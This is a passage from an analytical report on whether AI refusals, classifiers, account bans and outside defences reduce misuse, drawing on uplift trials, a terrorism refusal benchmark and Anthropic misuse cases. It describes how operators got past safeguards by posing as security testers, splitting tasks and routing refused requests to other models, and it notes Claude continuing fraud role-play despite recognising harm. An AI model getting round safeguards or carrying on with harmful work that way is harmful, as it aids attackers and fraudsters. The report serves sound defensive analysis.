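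In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with the internet alone had an accuracy of about 5%, while those with models reached just over 17%. This is a large gain, roughly three and a half times, although novices with models still got most of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

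The gain was especially clear on practical questions about laboratory work with viruses and other pathogens:

| Question set | Internet alone | Internet and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology techniques | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

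Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question on most sets, while the experts had 15 to 30. But time can't explain the gap between novices with models and novices without them, because both groups had the same limits.

The novices' notes help explain why searching was so much less useful. One person without a model wrote that the available resources were far too complex to understand. Another had to watch a whole video course to learn what a common genetics program did. The information was public, but these novices couldn't pick out what they needed or tell what it meant.

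The models gave no measurable advantage on one task, but this exception supports the same explanation. In a long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper that described the method. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that much of the models' value on such tasks lies in finding the right source among thousands. But this was only one task, with about 15 people, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

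Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with models. Novices ignored good advice, or chose the wrong answer when models disagreed. A user who learned when to rely on the models could have gained more than these participants did.

### Did safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dangerous information despite safeguards. This figure comes from an AI system that read the participants' notes, not from a survey question. The system found no complaints about refusals or safety filters in 89.6% of cases, but participants who easily got around a refusal might not have mentioned it.

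Many of the questions also looked like ordinary biology, so a model had little reason to refuse. The long virology exercise was more obviously dangerous, and when the researchers gave it directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. But participants could choose from models made by several companies, so someone refused by one could ask another. This is a realistic picture of how people use chatbots, and it raises s, the chance of substitution, in the formula.

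Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered anyone. That conclusion is fair for the tasks in their study and for models from mid-2025, most of which lacked the classifiers that protect the strongest models today. But the study doesn't show that people could have got help with a plan to make a weapon if they had stated it openly.

### How both results can hold

Written questions don't test physical skill. A person can correctly choose the next step in an experiment and then contaminate the sample. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what careful technique looks like.

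Time also matters. Most of Zhang and colleagues' written questions had to be answered within 90 minutes, while the laboratory participants had eight weeks. Those with only the internet could find a procedure, try it, see their cells die and look for the reason, which is feedback that a written exam doesn't give.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of novices can find a usable procedure online within several weeks, and 10% of those who find one can carry it out. Then 9% of novices succeed. A model that gives every novice a usable procedure raises this to only 10%. But the same model could multiply scores on a timed written test, where finding the procedure is the whole task.

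Hands-on skill can't be the full explanation, though. Growing cells takes a lot of it, yet models seemed to help most with that task, and more than half of the people without models also succeeded at it. Assembling DNA depends more on planning, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies for it. People with models submitted their first orders for materials sooner, but they ordered the correct materials at about the same rate as people without models. So part of the obstacle in 2025 was that the models made mistakes, which newer models may not make.

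Some participants also got less from the models than they could have. Two-fifths never uploaded a photo, although a photo can help a model work out what went wrong in an experiment. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and helped run the laboratory trial, says the result suggests less risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. It cautions that a trial can still understate what people will eventually do with a model, because users get better at asking and other developers build tools that make the model easier to use.

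### Questions from would-be attackers

These trials measured what people can do with a model's help, while Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tested whether models would give that help when asked. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) put nearly 2,500 questions about 26 kinds of terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each question was a single message in English, without a jailbreak or a follow-up.

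The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they refused at first but then supplied the content. A test that checked only for an opening refusal would have counted these answers as safe. Around a third of all answers gave usable help that is hard to find with a web search.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user said they wanted to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. Some of the extra answers may have been reasonable, since researchers do ask such questions, but attackers can also claim to be researchers.

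The averages mostly reflect open-weight models and are less informative about the best-protected hosted ones. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were among the safest models in the pilot. Two models with their refusals deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

### How the researchers compared answers with a search

To test whether AI models reveal more than a search engine does, Hadley's team had an AI agent search the web for answers to each question and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. They then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine of them gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

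This comparison is demanding because the agent did the searching and collecting for the imaginary attacker, which many of Zhang and colleagues' novices couldn't do well. An answer that beats the agent's summary might help a real novice even more than the comparison suggests.

But the result depends on how well the agent searched. If it missed a useful page, the model's answer would look more original than it was. An agent with more skill or time might have found enough to bring the count below 15.

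Counting the models that gave at least one such answer also doesn't measure how often they did. Suppose a model answers 50 weapons questions, with an independent 2% chance of exceeding the search results on each. It has a 64% chance of doing so at least once, and would then count the same as a model that did so every time. The figure of 15 therefore shows that the information was not always a search away, but not that it usually wasn't.

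Nobody tried to act on the answers either. Someone without the materials or the skill can still fail with an accurate procedure, as most of Active Site's participants did with much safer work. The benchmark is good evidence that many models will give dangerous help to people who ask, but weaker evidence of how much harm that help would add.

### Where a search is enough

How much a model adds depends on the kind of harm:

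| Kind of harm | What a search already gives | What a model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Many public instructions, of uneven quality | Choosing between them, correcting mistakes, answering questions |
| Biological weapons | Scientific papers, procedures and videos | Finding the right source, explaining it, working out why a step failed |
| Hacking | Known flaws and ready-made tools | Finding new flaws and carrying out the attack |
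| Fraud | Familiar scams to copy | Convincing messages in any language and in large numbers |

A search often turns up the basic facts about explosives, so a model that withholds one of them probably prevents little. Correcting someone's mistakes and answering their follow-up questions may help them more, particularly if they can't tell a good source from a bad one. Models in the counter-terrorism pilot refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. The low rate may matter little for knives, since an attacker needs hardly any technical help to use one, but it is much harder to defend for chemical weapons.

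Researchers disagree about how much such help changes terrorism overall. Broekaret and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of technology, conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones such as operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can build up over time. Dass doubts that AI alone will make attacks more successful, because success depends on many other things. Comparing a chatbot's facts with search results would also miss an effect that Emily Klein, who studies online extremism, described to DW. She said a chatbot can validate a person's grievances and encourage them towards something they already believe in, before they have asked for any instructions.

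The best evidence comes from biology, and it is mixed. Novices who had weeks to learn standard laboratory work did about as well with a search engine as with a model, but novices answering hard questions in a limited time did much worse with a search engine. A model probably helps most when an experiment fails for a reason that no single web page explains.

The objection is weakest for hacking, because a capable model can carry out an attack, which a search engine cannot do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, broke all the way into AISI's simulated company network. The whole task takes place on computers, so no laboratory work slows the attacker down. Refusing to explain an old, well-documented flaw still adds very little protection, since a search can find a description of the flaw and often a program that exploits it.

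Fraud is different because the offender usually has little to learn. Scammers are limited mostly by time and language. If a scammer can write 50 personal messages a day and one in 1,000 succeeds, they find a victim about every 20 days. If a model lets them send 5,000 equally convincing messages a day, they find five victims daily without learning anything new. A search engine can't do that work for them. But refusals may not help much, since a request for a friendly message about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice is real.

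### Experts and newer models

The evidence so far suggests that experts gain more from a model than students do, even though experts already know the literature and how to search it. In OpenAI's 2024 study, models raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic found a clearer effect in a trial of 33 biologists with PhDs, which it reported in 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Those with access to a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully viable, and the biologists did not carry any out in a laboratory. But even people with the expertise to make full use of a search engine did much better with a model.

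Experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask more precise questions, and they already have much of the tacit skill that novices lack. There are far fewer experts than novices, which lowers N in the formula, but their h could be much higher. Even a large trial of novices can't rule out this risk.

The results of the main laboratory trial also become outdated quickly. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and all the models that participants used are now more than a year old. METR recommends repeating such trials about every six months. It also recommends starting to design trials for teams of experts, though these teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a leading AI company.

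Larger trials are also possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-specialists. Large samples help most when a fair share of participants can finish the task. If only 6% succeed, as in the laboratory, even 500 people produce only about 30 successes to compare.

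## Does a barrier that can be bypassed still reduce misuse?

Trials measure how much a model helps volunteers, but they don't show how people who mean harm react when a model refuses them. The best evidence on that comes from real cases, few of which are public.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of publicly known cases in which people used AI for practical help with terrorism, extremist violence or mass attacks. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases and at least 11 AI tools, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The tracker links these cases to more than 70 deaths, but some of the attackers might have killed as many people without a chatbot.

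### What offenders did next

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. The company believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

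Claude's safety training was an obstacle at first, but the operators got past it by posing as security firms doing defensive tests and splitting the work into tasks that looked legitimate. Anthropic doesn't mention any later refusals. The group was slowed down instead by having to check Claude's results, because Claude sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Monitoring eventually caught the group because of its sustained activity, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations.

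A weapons cell in northern Yemen met more resistance when it used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the cell hid the software's purpose, spread the work over separate sessions and got some of the help it wanted. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic found the cell through an internal investigation and banned its accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

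Sometimes software automatically sends requests to another model to get around refusals. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. A military institute was to do the work. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic was worried enough to investigate who had sent the request. It came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

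Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator returned within days. The developers then added a test that failed if a sensitive biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers described it as a fix for over-refusal. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

In other cases there may have been no barrier to get around. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, investigators found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. If OpenAI's description is right, a refusal would have delayed him only by the time a web search takes.

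### The people who gave up

These cases all involve people who kept going. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack, gets a refusal and drops the idea will rarely appear in a court file or a company report.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack, and a refusal deters 700 of them. The other 300 carry on, and the police catch 30. The public record would include only the 30 whom the refusal failed to stop, even though it deterred 70% of those who asked. But the refusal wouldn't have prevented 700 attacks, because many of those people would never have gone beyond asking.

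People who run private models are also hard to find, since a case comes to light only if the police search a computer or the user tells someone. So the tracker probably overrepresents hosted chatbots. But part of the pattern may be real. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, and will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software.

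Company reports are selective in a different way. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it can describe only the misuse it detected. It found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is consistent with stronger safeguards pushing offenders away. But Fable 5 came out only in June and was offline for 19 days, so people had little time to misuse it and Anthropic had little time to notice.

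### Refusals that left people with less

A few cases in Anthropic's report give better evidence because they show what the same person did before and after encountering a safeguard.

A researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges were with two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its conclusion fits what these older models could do.

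A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but Claude did not help to single out those people.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems to train its own model. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. Zhipu's employees moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

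None of these people stopped what they were doing, but the bird-flu researcher got weaker help and Zhipu lost access to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's best public model. If we judged refusals only by whether the offender carried on, we would miss these effects and count all three refusals as failures.

### What burglars and car thieves do

Criminologists have studied a similar problem, called displacement, for decades. When better locks or lighting protect one street, burglars might move to the next.

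*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had shifted, for example to another place, time, target or method. It had shifted in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the protection ended. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the two, the amount of crime that moved to other areas tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

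The 26% is easy to misread. It is the share of observations in which researchers saw some displacement, so it doesn't mean that 26% of offenders moved. To estimate how much crime moves, Bowers and Johnson had earlier devised the weighted displacement quotient:

**WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)**

A is the number of crimes in the protected area, B the number in the area around it, and C the number in a larger comparison area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the measure. Dividing by C removes changes that happened everywhere.

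Suppose burglaries on a protected estate fall from 100 to 60, burglaries next door rise from 100 to 110, and the comparison area stays at 1,000. The quotient is 0.01 / −0.04, or −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved next door. A positive result would mean the neighbours benefited too, and a result below −1 would mean more crime moved than the measure prevented.

Nobody can calculate this for refusals. A provider can roughly estimate A, the misuse of its own model, but B would have to cover misuse of every other model, including private copies that nobody can observe.

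The comparison with burglary is also weaker than it seems. A burglar who moves has to learn a new area, and a thief who changes methods may need new skills, but a refused chatbot user can paste the same question into another chatbot within a minute. Users of the chikungunya platform didn't have to re-enter their question at all.

Car theft is a closer parallel. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell. Britain began to require them in 1971 but only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones, as Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues described in *Crime as Opportunity* (1976). AI safeguards today are much more like the British scheme, since some models have strong protection and others have almost none. Unlike Britain's unprotected cars, which were eventually scrapped, downloaded models don't wear out, although newer models do surpass them.

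Even when switching models is quick, a refused user may not know which one will comply, may worry that the request has attracted attention, or may have been acting on an impulse that soon passes. The research on ordinary crime is therefore a reasonable guide to how people with little commitment behave, but a poor guide to organised groups. Most of the groups that Anthropic blocked found another way to continue.

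### Only as safe as the weakest model?

FAR.AI is more pessimistic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a refused attacker will probably try several models until they give up, attract enough attention to get caught, or find a model they can break. Security would then depend heavily on the weakest leading model the attacker can access.

Suppose an attacker can try five models, and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing a request. The chance that at least one complies is 41%. If one of the five refuses only 20% of the time, that chance rises to 87%. Raising the other four from 90% to 99% would lower it only to 81%, so nearly all further improvement has to come from the weak model's developer.

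But the calculation assumes that people try every model and that all the answers are equally good. The bird-flu researcher got less help from a less protected model. Protection against misuse therefore depends on the least protected model that can do the job, which differs by task. A small uncensored model is enough to write an abusive message but may not be enough to attack a well-defended network.

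Many people also don't compare models before they ask. If extremists use whatever is at hand, as CSIS expects, their usual chatbot largely determines whether they meet a barrier. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how chatbots respond to users planning violence, most gave guidance on weapons, tactics and targets, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But Claude recognised the growing risk and discouraged the user, according to Taipei Times (2026). Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem found in its chatbot. Improving a popular chatbot with weak safeguards would immediately protect against its impulsive users, even if determined attackers moved to another model.

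### Layers, accounts and bans

Because refusals are imperfect, Anthropic wants to combine filters for the most dangerous content with vetted access and enough stored data to detect misuse. It acknowledges that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in advanced biology. In two of its cases, the classifier did little to stop researchers from redesigning toxins and venoms with Claude's help, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

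The chikungunya case is good evidence for this approach. The block did little by itself, because the platform could send the same request to another model. But it also prompted an investigation that uncovered the platform and the network behind it. Anthropic could then warn the authorities and other AI companies, which it could not have done if the classifier had only ended the conversation.

How much protection the layers add depends on whether the same attackers can bypass all of them. If three layers each stop half of all attackers, independently of one another, 12.5% get through. If the same skilled half can bypass every layer, 50% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems probably fall between these two cases.

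Some methods of hiding weaken several layers at once. A reseller can pass on requests from many customers through one account, which conceals who is asking. Some business services keep no record of conversations to review later, and the chikungunya platform's users continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen access keys, and mixed this traffic with that of the keys' real owners. When one stolen key is blocked, the attacker can switch to another.

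Bans are therefore better at interrupting misuse than at permanently excluding the people behind it. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Still, a ban can sometimes come early enough to limit the harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic says it removed the account before the network built a real audience. The ban may have helped less than this suggests, since Anthropic also notes that influence operations often fail to find an audience.

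Account monitoring can also find misuse that no single request reveals. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued. To refuse, Claude would have had to recognise the fraud from a single conversation, because only the provider could see the pattern of accounts and profiles.

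Anthropic studied a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that people were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their attacks. The set includes only bans with enough detail to analyse, so its size doesn't show how common such misuse is. The data also don't show how many of the banned users came back.

Detecting a dangerous user helps little if nobody acts on it. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff had flagged and banned the main suspect's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. The family of a badly injured girl is suing OpenAI for not notifying the police, Taipei Times reports. The ban could not prevent an attack that didn't depend on ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy is to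 notify the police about imminent and credible risks, but the company still has to judge which risks are imminent.

A stricter rule would send the police many more false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 users who write about violence is planning an attack, and a monitoring system flags 90% of those planners and 1% of everyone else. Among a million such users, it would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 other people. Human reviewers could narrow down the list, but they would have to read many private conversations. Some warning signs also build up slowly. The 16-year-old behind a school attack in Finland in May 2025 had spent months refining a manifesto with a chatbot, according to ASIS International. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that the Finnish attack, Tumbler Ridge and similar cases expose a gap in detection, because a chatbot can shape a person's grievances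 and intentions even when it works as its developer intended.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in the filters that email providers already use to catch phishing.

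Anthropic's cases partly support them. According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and devices with outdated software. Using stronger passwords and installing updates quickly protect against such attacks whichever model the attacker uses, including a private one.

But defences outside the model often act later. A social network usually sees a propaganda campaign only once its posts are circulating, while an AI provider may see it during planning. AI also helps attackers adapt to some of these defences. A Russian espionage group set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. This used to take people much longer, so each new detection rule now delays the attacker less.

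Software patching is harder to get around because it repairs the flaw itself. Once an organisation has installed a patch, an attacker with a private model can't use that flaw against it. But patches don't help against flaws that only the attacker knows about. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search network devices automatically and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. Criminals also study published patches and attack organisations that haven't yet installed them.

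Biology has fewer barriers of this kind, but one is gene-synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A person with an uncensored model still needs physical material, so screening can stop someone refusals can't. But screening has gaps. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported in 2024 that, in a test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that a model can help someone evade the checks. Screening also doesn't affect people who already have a virus, as the bird-flu researcher's group probably did.

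| Defence | Still works against a private model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Hardly, because the owner can remove them | Jailbreaks and switching to other models |
| Account monitoring and bans | No, because no provider sees the conversations | New accounts, resellers and stolen keys |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Yes | Suppliers that don't screen well, and people who already have a pathogen |
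| Software patching | Yes | Unknown flaws and slow installation |

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most persuasive about fraud and ordinary hacking, where other defences exist and a model often can't tell what a request is for. They are less persuasive about biological weapons, where a refusal may be one of only a few barriers that stop someone from causing very great harm, and the other barriers are also imperfect.

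Developers have to do some of the work of preventing misuse before they release a model that people can download. Researchers at UK AISI think the most important techniques include choosing training data carefully, to reduce the risk, and auditing with full access to the model, to measure it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for combining stronger safeguards with clear standards for release and a society better able to withstand misuse. This approach allows for the failure of some safeguards, which is realistic given how easily people remove refusals.

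### Buying time

Others support refusals for giving defenders time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. The value of that time depends on how fast the defenders work. Suppose refusals keep a new hacking ability from most attackers for five months. If organisations repair 15% of their remaining vulnerable systems each month, 44% of the initially vulnerable systems will still be vulnerable at the end. If they repair only 2% a month, 90% will be. The same refusals therefore prevent far more harm in the first case.

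*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that built-in safeguards offer "little to no defense" once models are open, partly because many developers of open models add few safeguards. This is a strong objection to relying on refusals after an equally capable open model appears, but it doesn't apply to the months before that.

The safeguards on hosted models may also affect how long that period lasts. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a process called distillation, to gain some of its abilities with less work. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's attempts to do this. It says its own research shows that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects, and the stronger model's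 safeguards don't carry over.

This makes account controls more important than they look. A provider could refuse every dangerous request and still shorten its lead by answering millions of harmless ones for a competitor. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, and it doesn't estimate how much sooner the copying let them release their models. Zhipu's failure with Fable suggests refusals can slow the copying of one skill, but Zhipu then turned to two less protected models, so the delay may have been short.
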